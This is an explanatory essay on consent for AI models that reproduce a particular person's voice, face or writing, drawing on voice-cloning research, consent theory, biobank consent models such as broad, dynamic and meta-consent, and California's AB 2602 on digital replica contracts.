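# Consent for AI Models That Reproduce a Particular Person

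## What it means to model a person, and what consent changes

AI systems can now read a new sentence aloud in a particular person's voice, put her face into a video she never appeared in, or answer a letter in her style. A model of a person is an AI system, or part of one, that someone makes or uses to produce output that passes for a particular person's voice, appearance or manner of expression. The output is a replica, and the recordings, images or writings it comes from are the source data. Some people commission replicas of themselves, and others discover one that a stranger has made. The harder cases lie between these, when a person agreed to something, perhaps a recording session or a page of terms, and somebody later wants to do more with the result.

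Whether a replica wrongs the person it reproduces depends a good deal on what she agreed to. Medicine, law and philosophy each have developed views about consent, but applying them to AI requires knowing at what point a person's material enters the system, which varies by technique.

### Three routes to a replica

The simplest way to model a person is to train a model on that person's data. Engineers take a general model that already turns text into speech and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on one speaker's recordings and transcripts. The result is a dedicated model, which can be a full model, an add-on file or a stored voice profile for one person. Its owner can keep, license or delete it separately from the general system. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a light version of this fine-tuning as the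 last stage in training the team's speech system.

Text works in much the same way. With the philosopher Daniel Dennett's permission, researchers built a chatbot of him from his public writings and GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models*, a summary of related research at the University of Toronto, reports a test in which people tried to tell Dennett's real answer from four written by the chatbot. They were right 1.2 times out of five on average, where guessing would give one, and experts on his work were right about half the time.

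A person's work or voice can also be used to train a model that nobody built to reproduce her. Developers train general systems on very large collections, such as the more than five million hours of speech in ten languages used for Qwen3-TTS. How easily a user can reproduce one contributor varies with the medium. Image generators can take names in prompts, and *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that DALL·E 2 could already make a picture in a specific artist's style, although imitating individuals was not its main purpose. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used VoiceBox, a speech generator that speaks in a different voice each time it runs if it is given text without a voice sample. A speaker in the training data of such a system has contributed to its general ability, but users may have no obvious way to request her voice by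 name.

Zero-shot cloning needs no training on the person at all. A user supplies a short sample at the moment of use, about three seconds in current systems, and the system speaks in that voice. Kim and colleagues write the task as

$$\theta(x^s, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk=s}$$

where θ is the model, *xˢ* is a recording of speaker *s*, *y* is the text to speak, and the right-hand side is speech that delivers *y* in the voice of *s*. The expression holds whether or not *s* was among the speakers whose recordings trained θ.

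VoiceBox learns to clone voices by filling gaps in recordings. Its developers blank out part of a recording, and the model has to restore it from the transcript and the surrounding sound. To do that well, it has to match the speaker. For cloning, the model treats the sample as the surrounding sound and the new sentence as the gap to fill. Qwen3-TTS offers two other methods. It can condense the sample into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds, which is quick enough for live use. Or it can continue from the sample and its transcript, which preserves more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. It can also reproduce a voice in another language, so a Chinese speaker's replica can speak Korean.

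Adding cloning to a system that lacks it takes surprisingly little. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), researchers began with a generator that makes video with a soundtrack but gives the user no control over whose voice is heard. They added one layer to its audio half, trained it a little further and supplied a short reference recording at the time of use. To judge the result they measured speaker similarity, a score of how alike two recordings sound. A network turns each recording into an embedding, *a* and *b*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

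$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A higher value means a closer match. The researchers tested 674 pairings of a speaker with a text, covering 30 speakers, and the adapted system scored higher than five specialised voice-cloning systems on all three scoring networks they tried. Software produced these scores, so they do not show whether the replicas would fool a listener who knows the speaker.

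Copying a person's face has required little source data for some time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues noted in 2022 that a face-swapping program could run on one consumer graphics card and work from a single image of the target, though images with more angles and lighting conditions produced a better video. To imitate someone's writing, a user can paste a few of that person's letters into a chatbot's prompt and ask for another in the same style.

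Consent to training and consent to reproduction are separate questions. A singer who keeps her recordings out of every training set can still be cloned by anyone who has three seconds of her voice. This also complicates "unlearning", the attempt to remove what a trained model has learned about someone. Conversely, a speaker whose interviews are in a five-million-hour training collection may never be replicated. She might still object to the use of her recordings, and a promise never to imitate her would not answer that objection.

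The routes also differ in who is in a position to ask for consent. Whoever trains a dedicated model has the source data beforehand and usually knows whose it is. With zero-shot cloning, the user picks the target, and the developer may never learn who it was. The Qwen team released its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download and run them, so people can clone a voice without any company being involved. The ethics statement in the *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another system with zero-shot cloning, lists impersonation, voice synthesis without consent and attempts to trick speaker-verification systems among the possible misuses.

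### Mimetic models, twins and duplicates

A system can imitate a person's behaviour as well as their voice or face. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had built models that predict the moves of individual chess players. When they prepared to publish these models, they found no guidance on how to handle them and no established name for them. They proposed the term "mimetic model" for an algorithm that learns from a specific individual's data in some domain and simulates how that person would behave in new situations. Such a model responds to whoever or whatever it interacts with, whereas most deepfakes present a fixed performance that someone planned in advance. By this distinction, an advertisement in a cloned voice is a deepfake, while a telephone line that converses with callers as the same person is much closer to a mimetic model.

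The definition is narrower than "model of a person" because it requires training on the individual's data, which zero-shot cloning does not. Its account of who is involved applies however the model is made. The *target* is the person imitated, the *creator* builds the model, the *operator* uses it, and the *interactor* deals with it, as a customer or an opponent might. If the target, creator and operator are all one person, as when someone trains a model to answer her own email, consent is mostly not a concern, and the main question is what to tell her correspondents. When they are different people, consent is an issue in every scenario that McIlroy-Young and colleagues consider, including those without deception. For example, a man might rehearse a first date many times with a model of the woman he is about to meet. Even if he built it entirely from things she had knowingly made public,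 it would give him an advantage she does not know about and never agreed to.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better for the person it imitates. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call this accuracy "fidelity" and argue that damage to the person's reputation could grow with it. People dismiss a crude imitation's blunders as the machine's, but when a model is usually right, they are more likely to attribute its occasional offensive remark to the person.

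Companies and some academics have preferred a stronger term, "digital twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object to it in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*. The term comes from engineering, where it means a virtual representation of a physical system that is continuously updated with new data. A car's dashboard display meets that definition, but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however accurate it is. Engineers can also measure how closely a twin matches the turbine or aircraft it represents. A chatbot built from a dead man's emails has no live data stream, and no instrument measures how closely it matches him. Yet the company Eternos has marketed its systems as preserving a person's "essence".

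Annoni and colleagues require strong similarity rather than perfect sameness, since human twins differ too, and they distinguish three readings of what has to be similar. The behaviourist reading requires only that people who know the person, and ideally the person herself, recognise the output as something she could plausibly have said. The representational and phenomenal readings require similarity beyond output. Annoni and colleagues conclude that current systems satisfy none of the three. The Dennett experiment makes this conclusion less secure for the behaviourist reading than for the other two, because readers who knew his work well were wrong about half the time. But the experiment covered only short written answers on his own subject, and a reader picking out an answer as typical of Dennett is weaker evidence of similarity than Dennett endorsing it.

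"Digital duplicate" has also drawn the complaint that it suggests a complete copy. Philosophers who favour the term grant that the copies are partial and may reproduce only a voice or a way of arguing. They keep it because such a system is supposed to do the person's job in at least some settings, which a vaguer word like "simulation" would not convey. That defence is reasonable in a journal article, which has room to define the term, but on a consent form both "digital twin" and "digital duplicate" could mislead the person signing. A person consents to an act under some description of it, and "we will create your digital twin" is a poor description of a publisher fitting a speech model to somebody's recordings.

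### What consent changes

Suppose a voice actor records ten hours of speech for an audiobook publisher, and the publisher trains a voice model on the recordings. Later, the publisher wants to use the model in advertisements, put the voice into a chatbot that speaks as her, and train a general speech model on the recordings. All of this can be done with existing techniques.

Her consent matters because it changes the publisher's duties. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, specifies that this duty is owed to the person who consents. If I own a painting, I have a claim against you that you leave it alone, and you owe me the corresponding duty. When I agree that you may burn it, I cancel that duty, and you no longer wrong *me* by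 burning it.

Healey argues that all consent does directly is release someone from a duty owed to the consenter. Other duties can remain, so an act may still be wrong after consent, although some philosophers have said that consent makes a wrong act right. If a painting's owner agrees to let you burn it, you may still have promised a third person not to, or the painting may be a masterpiece that nobody ought to destroy. You may also owe the consenter something further. A patient who agrees to either of two operations releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut, but she still wrongs him if she chooses the one she believes is worse for him. Similarly, an actor's agreement to a cloned advertisement would settle her complaint about the cloning, but it would not change what the publisher owes to listeners who mistake the endorsement for a real one.

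All this assumes that she has a claim over her voice to waive. The standard examples of what people have such claims over are bodies and belongings, and a voice is not clearly either. Anyone may listen to it, and a talented impressionist can imitate it without touching her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the philosopher Nir Eyal surveys the grounds on which people have defended consent requirements in medicine, including self-ownership and personal integrity. Self-ownership treats a person as holding something like property rights in herself, but Eyal finds that it either restates the consent requirement or needs a further argument about which rights it includes. Personal integrity allows for degrees. Touching someone's cheek without permission is worse than touching her shoes, and touching her shoes is still a small wrong even when she is not wearing them.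 On that view, her voice is plausibly well protected, since other people and banks' verification systems use it to identify her. This supports a claim against reproducing her voice more readily than a claim against every analysis of a recording.

Bioethicists commonly require five things for valid consent: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation. Capacity means the person can make the decision at the time. If a physician gives a patient a sedative that dulls his sense of risk and then gets his agreement to an operation, the patient's consent is not valid.

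The party asking for consent has a duty to disclose. In Dougherty's example, a physician removes a man's prostate without telling him that the operation will leave him sterile. The man would have refused if he had known. Dougherty explains the failure by the general principle that if I have a duty to help you decide, and you agree because I neglected that duty, I cannot appeal to your agreement. So if a publisher already plans to build a voice model but gives an actor a form about studio recording, it gains no permission to build the model if she signed only because she did not know about it. If she would have signed anyway, she could still complain that the publisher was careless, but that is a different and less serious complaint.

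Different legal standards in medicine have required doctors to disclose what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know given her own values. If the last standard applied to models of people, the publisher would have to tell an actor who hates gambling that betting firms were among its likely clients, even if most actors would not care.

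Understanding is the most disputed of the conditions. Patients and research participants regularly fail to grasp basic facts they have just been told. If valid consent requires them to understand the purpose, risks and alternatives, much of ordinary medicine proceeds without valid consent. Some philosophers accept that result because they think nobody can authorise what she does not understand. Others hold that a person need only understand roughly what she is agreeing to, provided that the other side took reasonable steps to explain the rest. Dougherty holds that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements, each covering some information that the other does not. For voice models, the lenient view might require a speaker to understand only that a machine will speak in her voice. The stricter view would also require her to understand that it can say sentences she never read, and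 in languages she does not speak.

Consent must be voluntary, which rules out coercion. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she agrees. It is harder to judge whether consent is voluntary when someone's other options are bad. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary describes a hypothetical tutoring company that requires its tutors to let it build models of them from their emails. A tutor with rent to pay may feel she has no choice. But a patient who will die without an unpleasant drug also has no decent alternative, and doctors may surely treat him if he agrees. One response that Eyal discusses is to ask whether the offer itself unfairly removes options. A publisher comes closer to doing this when it makes cloning a new condition of work the actor already had than when it offers the actor extra money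 for cloning.

Finally, she has to authorise the act, normally through some outward sign, as a patient does by holding out an arm for the needle. Silence counts as authorisation only where a convention gives it that meaning, and a person who fails to object to a clause she never saw has not authorised it.

The publisher might satisfy all five conditions on the day of the recording and still lack permission for what it wants to do later, because consent has a scope. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, asks which acts a given act of consent permits. Biobanks have the same difficulty with stored tissue. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, compare the remedies, including broad consent to future studies described only in outline and dynamic consent through an online platform.

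Each of the three later uses departs from the actor's original agreement in a different way. The advertisements also use the dedicated model to read a script, but they associate her with products. A language model will write the chatbot's replies to strangers, and neither she nor the publisher will read them first. Using her recordings to train a general model may not produce a replica of her at all. Her ten hours would be about two millionths of a collection the size of Qwen's. Even if she refuses that use, a listener with the audiobook and a downloaded model could clone her voice the same afternoon.

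## How biobanks obtain consent for research not yet planned

Like the audiobook publisher, biobanks have faced the problem of new uses for old material, in their case since the 1990s. A biobank stores human samples, such as blood, urine or tissue, and information about the people who gave them, for use in many different studies. UK Biobank set out to recruit 500,000 people aged 40 to 69, and it gathers data about them for as long as they take part. Participants in the CHRIS study, a smaller project in the Italian Alps, agree to let researchers keep their samples for 30 years.

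Biobank research differs from an ordinary clinical trial in three ways, according to Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*. Researchers may use the same stored samples dozens or hundreds of times a year, they keep them for years or decades, and they collect them before anyone has thought of most of the studies that will use them. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) write in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* that nobody anticipated the value of sequencing the whole genome of every sample in a biobank, or that drug companies would invest in collections the public had originally paid for.

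The risks to the donor also differ from those of a trial, which can injure her. Once a biobank has her blood, she faces almost no physical danger, but her medical or genetic information may leak, or researchers may use her sample for something she objects to. The best-known case of the second problem happened in Arizona.

### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have a high rate of diabetes. In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members to look for a genetic cause of the disease. The donors understood that they were helping with diabetes research, but the form they signed described a much broader study of the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders".

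Scientists later used the blood in research on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration into the Americas. Members of the tribe learned of this only in 2003, when one of them, Carletta Tilousi, attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood. The geneticist responsible for the work defended it as ethical. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the consent had been valid.

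The later studies did not physically harm the donors, but the donors complained that their blood had been used for purposes they would have refused. Research on schizophrenia and inbreeding threatened to stigmatise them, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account that it had lived in the canyon from the beginning. Schizophrenia is arguably a "behavioral/medical disorder", the wording used in the consent form, so a lawyer could say the donors had agreed to that research even though they had no idea of it. The same wording did not cover the migration research, because ancient migration is not a disorder.

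### Five ways of asking

Under **specific consent**, researchers go back to the donor before each new study. They tell her its aims, its risks and who is running it, and she accepts or refuses. If she has lost the capacity to decide, a surrogate decides for her. An ethics committee still reviews the study, but only the donor or her surrogate decides whether her sample is used in it. Under this model, the Havasupai could have refused each project.

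The drawback of study-specific consent is that biobanks must ask donors repeatedly. Staff have to trace people who enrolled years ago, and those who reply may differ from those who do not, which would bias the results. Donors who receive many requests may also stop reading them, a problem known as consent fatigue. Mikkelsen and colleagues add that a form about one study misdirects donors' attention, because the chance of a leak depends mostly on how the biobank stores and shares data.

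Most biobanks use some version of **broad consent**. At enrolment, the donor learns the biobank's general aims, its rules on access and who oversees it, then says yes or no once. After that, the managers and an ethics committee decide which studies fall within what she agreed to. This is the cheapest arrangement, and Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that a biobank can spend some of the savings on a proper conversation with each donor at the start.

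Actual consent forms have often been less informative than this description suggests. *A template for broad consent in biobank research* (Strech, Bein and colleagues, 2016) reports a comparison of forms from 30 German biobanks against 41 points drawn from research guidelines. The forms covered between nine and 36 of these points. Nearly all explained the purpose of the research, but only nine of the 30 mentioned future developments and changes, which are what make the consent broad. All 53 German research ethics committees later agreed on a standard template, which states explicitly that researchers may use donors' samples for purposes still unknown.

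**Tiered consent** lets the donor choose which kinds of research may use her sample. She might allow cancer research but not psychiatric research, or university projects but not commercial ones. The biobank's staff then decide which category each new study belongs to. They also have to record her choices in a form that stays with the sample. Wiertz and Boldt note that doing this on a large scale would require standard labels, since otherwise nobody can guarantee that later researchers will follow her choices.

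The categories donors tick on consent forms cause more trouble than the record-keeping. Much research at public institutions now involves private partners, so the distinction between "public" and "private" research may hardly exist. Mikkelsen and colleagues also imagine a donor who ticks "cancer research" on the assumption that it will never involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes a standard technique in one branch of cancer research. The biobank didn't record her assumption, so it sends her sample to a study she would have refused.

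With **dynamic consent**, the donor has an online account where she can read about current research and change her choices. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform that keeps her past and present decisions and can attach them electronically to each sample, so that a researcher can immediately check what she allows. How much she decides herself depends on the biobank, which can set up the platform to ask her about every study or to accept one broad consent and then only keep her informed.

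Such a platform is expensive to build, though its supporters expect it to be fairly cheap to run. It may exclude people who are uncomfortable with computers. A clinic can give a donor privacy and a trained person to talk to, but if she fills in the form online at home, nobody can tell whether a relative is looking over her shoulder.

**Meta-consent** lets donors choose how a biobank will seek their consent. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed it for health data in general as well as for biobanks. A donor might give one broad consent to all publicly funded public health research, ask for a separate request whenever a study has military applications, and refuse commercial use altogether. She can also set different rules for different kinds of data, such as her genome. Under Ploug and Holm's proposal, people would make these choices when they reach adulthood and be reminded every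 few years to review them. The biobank still faces the difficulties of sorting research into categories, and it must also be able to request consent for each study, because any donor may ask for that.

### Can a donor agree to research nobody has thought of?

Critics of broad consent say that it cannot be informed consent. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent to research is valid only if the donor is adequately informed.
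2. To be adequately informed, she must know who will use her sample, for what purpose and at what risk to her.
3. On the day she donates, nobody knows these things about most future studies.
4. Therefore her broad consent to those studies is not valid.

Both sides accept that consent must be informed and that the details of future studies are unknown. Defenders of broad consent, such as the Swedish ethicist Gert Helgesson, argue that the donor does not need to know those details. Manson (2019) explains why most clearly in *The biobank consent debate*. Consent always applies to a set of actions, and a person can be well or badly informed about a set of any size. If the biobank truthfully tells a donor what kinds of researchers may use her sample and for what kinds of purposes, she knows what she is agreeing to, even without knowing the specific studies.

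Sheehan and colleagues call the critics' mistake the "fallacy of specific consent". People often let others decide for them without losing their autonomy, for example when they ask a friend to order for them in a restaurant. Before doing this, they need to know how the friend will choose, and with what aims and values, rather than the ingredients of every dish.

This seems right, and it is enough to defeat premise 2 as a general rule. But a friend who orders dinner usually knows what the other person likes, and the worst result is a bad meal, whereas a biobank does not know which of its donors would object to cloning. Sheehan and colleagues also compare research participation to marriage, where people commit to an uncertain future with a great deal at stake. But married people generally know what the other is doing, while a donor who gave blood fifteen years ago may have forgotten that the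 biobank exists.

Mikkelsen and colleagues raise another objection to premise 2. They argue that people are told about risks so that they can judge the ones that matter. In a biobank, these risks come from its security, its sharing policy and the competence of its staff, which it can describe from the start. Wiertz and Boldt answer that this treats self-determination as a matter of avoiding harm. A donor may also want to decide which research she supports, and good data security does not address her objection to what the scientists are trying to find out.

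That objection counts against the argument about risk, but Mikkelsen and colleagues do not rely on that argument alone. They ask whether a consent procedure tells donors about the relevant risks and benefits, lets them judge whether the research fits their values, and protects them for as long as they take part, including by giving them a real opportunity to reconsider. Ordinary broad consent does only the first of these. They conclude that it is acceptable only if it is also "deep", which adds two requirements.

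One safeguard is a separate review of scope. Besides the usual questions about safety and scientific merit, reviewers must decide whether each new study falls within what donors agreed to. They can only judge this if the original form states the biobank's core values and names the areas of research it excludes. The other safeguard is to inform donors regularly, perhaps once a year, about completed, newly approved and planned research. The form would state that a donor's consent no longer holds if the biobank stops informing her.

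The review would have stopped the migration research on the Havasupai samples, because that research clearly did not concern "disorders". It might well have allowed the schizophrenia research. In that case, the tribe would have relied on the yearly report for protection, and its members would have read about the project in a newsletter instead of learning of the research by chance in 2003.

Mikkelsen and colleagues admit that deep consent has drawbacks. A tightly defined scope will rule out some valuable studies that donors would have gladly supported if asked, and reviewers will misjudge some donors' values in borderline cases. Specific consent protects people better on this point, but Mikkelsen and colleagues prefer broad consent because of specific consent's other failings.

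### Should donors choose how they are asked?

Ploug and Holm think it is a mistake to argue over which consent procedure is best for everybody. People differ in how much they trust researchers and in what they care about, so a single procedure will ask too much of some and too little of others. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017), which used a smartphone application in Denmark to test letting people choose how they consent, lists four reasons for asking people: they can approve or disapprove of a project's purpose, guard against harm (including stigma attached to a group they belong to), control private information, and keep their trust in the health professionals who hold it. A donor may care about only one of these. Ploug and Holm conclude that anyone who wants to protect and promote autonomy should also respect a person's wish to consent in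 a particular way.

Manson replies that a donor's preference does not create an obligation to satisfy it, just as wanting a free laptop would not oblige anyone to provide one. Consent rules have to balance the interests of donors, researchers and future patients. Letting each donor choose her own rules does not settle what that balance should be, any more than letting each citizen choose a tax system would settle how much tax people ought to pay.

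Manson's argument about autonomy uses the example of lending a camera. Suppose I will lend you my camera for a long holiday only if you contact me before using it in the rain. You wrong me if you accept and then ignore the condition, but not if you tell me that you will be out of reach and would rather borrow someone else's. Similarly, a biobank may offer one set of terms and recruit the people who accept them, since it seldom needs any particular person. It must not coerce or mislead anyone, and it must tell people what they need to know to judge its proposal. He denies that it must also increase their autonomy in general, because such a duty might require it to mend someone's leaking roof so that she could think about the form without distraction.

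In the camera example, Manson explicitly assumes that the terms on offer meet a decent minimum. The wider debate is about whether broad consent meets that minimum. His argument therefore shows that a biobank whose broad consent is adequate need not offer anything more, but it cannot show that the consent is adequate.

Manson also expects meta-consent to cost more than either alternative. If 30,000 participants choose to hear about every study, the biobank can write to all of them in a second, but it must wait for each to respond. It must also keep track of who wanted what and avoid bothering those who asked to be left alone. Manson concedes that he has no reliable costings.

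Ploug and Holm replied that broad consent expires. Scientists adopt new methods, pursue new purposes and combine new types of data, and biobanks change how they are governed. Eventually the donor's original agreement no longer describes what is happening. Manson (2020) objected that meta-consent includes broad consent among its options, so if broad consent expires, that option does too. The biobank would then have to keep going back even to people who had asked it not to, and meta-consent would become a more burdensome version of dynamic consent. Ploug and Holm (2020) insisted in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* that the problem is real and that meta-consent run as a single national platform solves it and avoids the objections about cost.

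Ploug and Holm have the stronger argument about the expiry of consent. A donor who agreed to blood tests in 1995 did not agree to everything a laboratory can now do with blood, and the Havasupai case shows how broadly researchers can interpret a short phrase in a consent form. But expiry is a reason to ask donors again from time to time, which a biobank can do without letting each donor design her own procedure. Periodic reminders would address much of the problem in either system. Sharing one platform across a country would reduce the expense for each biobank, but whether the total is worth paying remains an open question.

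### Who decides whether a study is acceptable?

Dynamic consent has met a different objection, that it gives donors a job that belongs to an ethics committee. Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2013) reports this objection from an article by Norwegian research ethicists. It also reports their worry about the "therapeutic misconception", the belief that a research project exists to look after the participant's own health. A donor who regularly hears from scientists about her samples could easily come to believe this.

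The worry about ethics committees is that donors may end up judging studies in their place. A committee can examine a proposal at length, call on experts and consider people outside the study, including future patients. If the biobank sends the proposal to thousands of donors instead, each has to judge it alone, probably in a few minutes. A donor may approve a poor study because it sounds kind, or refuse a good one because of its title. The biobank might also come to treat a donor's approval as a substitute for its own judgement.

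Sheehan and colleagues develop this into what they call the authority problem, which asks why a person who may decide whether to take part should also decide how. A customer in a sandwich shop rightly chooses the filling, because the shop exists to please her. An airline passenger chooses whether to fly but cannot redirect the plane. A volunteer on an overseas aid programme chooses whether to join, but the organisers plan the work, since the people they help would suffer if volunteers kept changing the arrangements. Sheehan and colleagues think medical research most resembles the aid programme. They propose that donors consent to a system of governance, with a right to withdraw on terms set out beforehand.

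The comparison with the plane is weak, because a biobank can often leave one person's sample out of the next study without affecting anyone else. The aid programme is a better parallel. It shows that the argument for letting organisers set the terms depends on the work being meant to benefit others and on the organisers knowing how to do it. Without that public purpose, the donor starts to look more like the customer.

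In *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), who run CHRIS, say that critics have misunderstood how dynamic consent works in practice. Participants agree to research within broad areas, such as heart disease and neurological health, under fixed rules of access and oversight, rather than approving each study. They must agree to some items on the consent form, including storing samples and drawing up family trees. If a participant refuses one of these, an assistant explains why it matters, and if she still refuses, she cannot take part. Participants can choose whether to share data with outside researchers, be contacted again, and receive results, and can decide what happens to their samples if they die or become incapable of deciding.

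This answers the objection about ethical review, at least for CHRIS, because CHRIS has kept most of broad consent and added some adjustable settings. A platform that asked donors about every project would still be open to the Norwegian ethicists' criticism.

### How donors use the choices they have

CHRIS also provides the longest record of what donors do with such a system. It recruited 13,393 adults between 2011 and 2018, and 22 of them, about one in 600, changed any of their choices in that period. The most common change was to whether they wanted to hear about findings relevant to their health. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, although one came more than five years later.

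Their first answers about data sharing were nearly unanimous. Among participants whose samples went into the biobank, 99.7% allowed researchers to share coded data with partner institutions, and 98.6% allowed sharing through databases open to the scientific community. They were less united about what should happen after death or incapacity: 86.4% wanted research to continue, 8.7% wanted their samples and data made anonymous, and 4.9% wanted them destroyed. A single rule that research continue would have gone against the wishes of nearly one participant in seven, far more than a single broad consent to sharing would have.

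Mascalzoni and colleagues defend CHRIS's elaborate consent system, though only 22 people have used it to change their minds. They point out that participants in a 2014 survey valued having that option, and that more may use it as the study grows and shares more data. They are assessing their own project, and they did not carry out a formal evaluation. They do report that replacing the staff's spoken introduction with a film, which any biobank could do, cut the time needed to explain the study from about 20 minutes to about five. Staff also thought that people understood it better.

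Donors made more use of the options in Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian project that screened people for genetic conditions they might pass on to their children. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (2026) found that 23.5% of participants answered optional questions about later use of their samples and data. Those who answered were more willing to share with universities and charities than with governments or companies. The rest may have been content with broad consent, or may have skipped the questions because they were optional. The CHRIS form required an answer to every question.

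In the Australian project, people made 60.6% of the changes to their answers during the first consent session. A significant number of people made changes in the week after they received their test results or heard that the online portal was closing, since both events reminded them that the choices existed.

An American study suggests that a reminder can lead many participants to change their choices. *Exploring perspectives of interest-holders on the use of health and genomic data* (2026), a systematic review, describes interviews in which researchers asked biobank participants again whether their next of kin should have access to their samples after they died, and 40% gave a different answer from the one they had given at enrolment. This figure is not directly comparable with the one in 600 in CHRIS, because the question and the population differ. But firmer opinions among the Alpine villagers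 in CHRIS probably don't explain the whole gap, since interviewers asked the American participants directly, while CHRIS participants had to log in to a platform.

The small number of changes in CHRIS is therefore weak evidence that donors' wishes stay the same, and better evidence that people rarely revisit a choice unless prompted. This should worry defenders of broad consent, who also treat a donor's silence as continuing agreement.

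The same review cites interviews with European survivors of cardiac arrest. Most thought broad consent appropriate, and some felt that further contact would burden them, their families and the researchers. By contrast, *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (2024) reports that 13 people interviewed for a programme in Queensland liked the idea of dynamic consent. Thirteen interviews can help a team design a platform but provide little evidence of how many donors would use it.

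*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) proposes a compromise after interviewees raised concerns about transparency, control and the length of time involved. Donors would give broad consent once. An app would then tell them regularly which studies were using their data, and they could withdraw from some or all of them. This goes further than the yearly report that Mikkelsen and colleagues want, because a donor could leave one study without leaving the biobank.

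### What broad consent depends on

Broad consent's defenders do not claim that a signature on a vague form is enough. They rely on conditions that a well-run biobank can meet, and anyone who wants to borrow the model for voices or faces has to ask whether those conditions hold there as well:

- The risk to donors is low. Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that physical risk is minimal once the biobank has the sample, and that the remaining risks depend mainly on how it is run.
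- The biobank protects donors' identities. Wiertz and Boldt hold that strong data protection makes less specific consent acceptable. In CHRIS, researchers share coded data with partners under binding agreements.
- Donors know the framework they are joining. A 2015 draft declaration by the World Medical Association, which Strech and colleagues quote, would have biobanks explain their purpose, what they collect, who will have access, how they are governed and how they protect privacy.
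- People other than the researchers review each use. Manson describes broad consent as permission for uses that semi-independent bodies monitor and approve, and Mikkelsen and colleagues require a separate decision on whether each study falls within the consent.
- The research benefits the public. Sheehan and colleagues base researchers' authority to set the terms partly on the aim of improving the health of future patients.
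- Donors continue to hear what the biobank is doing. Mikkelsen and colleagues make the validity of the consent depend on this, and Sheehan and colleagues also include regular updates in their proposal.
- Donors have a way out. Mikkelsen and colleagues ask for a right of withdrawal that people remember and can use, while Sheehan and colleagues would let the biobank decide in advance whether leaving ends all use of a sample or only future use.

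## What law and contracts require before a voice or likeness is copied

Few of these conditions hold when a company copies somebody's voice. The audiobook publisher has no independent committee to decide whether the actor's consent covers an advertisement. It works for profit, so it cannot appeal to the interests of future patients. It also cannot conceal the actor's identity, since it is paying for a voice that listeners may recognise.

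Lawmakers and unions have focused on the contract in which a person agrees to be copied. Their rules concern how precisely the contract describes the uses, who advised the person signing it and how long the permission lasts. The rules also differ on which acts need permission. For example, a law against publishing an unauthorised replica may still allow a company to build the model that produced it.

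### When a replica clause fails in California

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, applies to agreements for personal or professional services, which would include the actor's recording contract. It grew out of the 2023 strike by SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors and many voice actors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, describes the union's fear that studios would obtain consent to replicas at "initial employment" and then reuse actors' scans in other productions without paying them again. Ash Kalra, who wrote the bill, complained that some contracts already granted full use of a performer's voice and likeness forever.

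The law makes a contract term unenforceable only if three conditions all hold:

1. The term allows someone to create and use a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work she would otherwise have done in person.
2. The term does not include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented her in the way the law specifies. A lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights for her, and the commercial terms must appear clearly and conspicuously in a document she signed or initialled. A union must represent workers who do the job in question, and its collective agreement must expressly address digital replicas.

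If any one of these is missing, the term remains enforceable. Kalra described the bill as requiring both informed consent and proper representation, but its wording requires less. An actor without a lawyer is bound if the term describes the uses well enough, and even a term that describes almost nothing may be binding if the actor's lawyer negotiated the deal.

An exception also covers uses that fit the rest of the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. The publisher could probably rely on it to regenerate one mispronounced word in the audiobook, even if the contract never mentioned such repairs, but the exception would hardly cover a betting advertisement.

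Suppose the contract lets the publisher use "a digital version of the performer's voice in any media", and the actor signed it without a lawyer or union. The advertisements are the easiest use to assess. Someone would otherwise have paid her or another actor to read them, so the digital version would replace her work and the term is probably unenforceable. The chatbot is harder to assess because nobody would have hired her to talk to thousands of strangers at once. The publisher could argue that it doesn't replace anything she would have done in person. A court might well reject such a narrow reading, but the law's wording leaves room for it. Training a general speech model on her recordings is even less likely to be covered, because the model may never produce a replica of her.

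When a term fails, the rest of the contract remains in force, but the publisher lacks the permission it thought it had. The actor then needs another law to stop the publisher. The committee's analysis cites an older California statute that lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their voice or likeness on goods or in advertising without prior consent. That statute would help her more clearly with the advertisements than with the chatbot.

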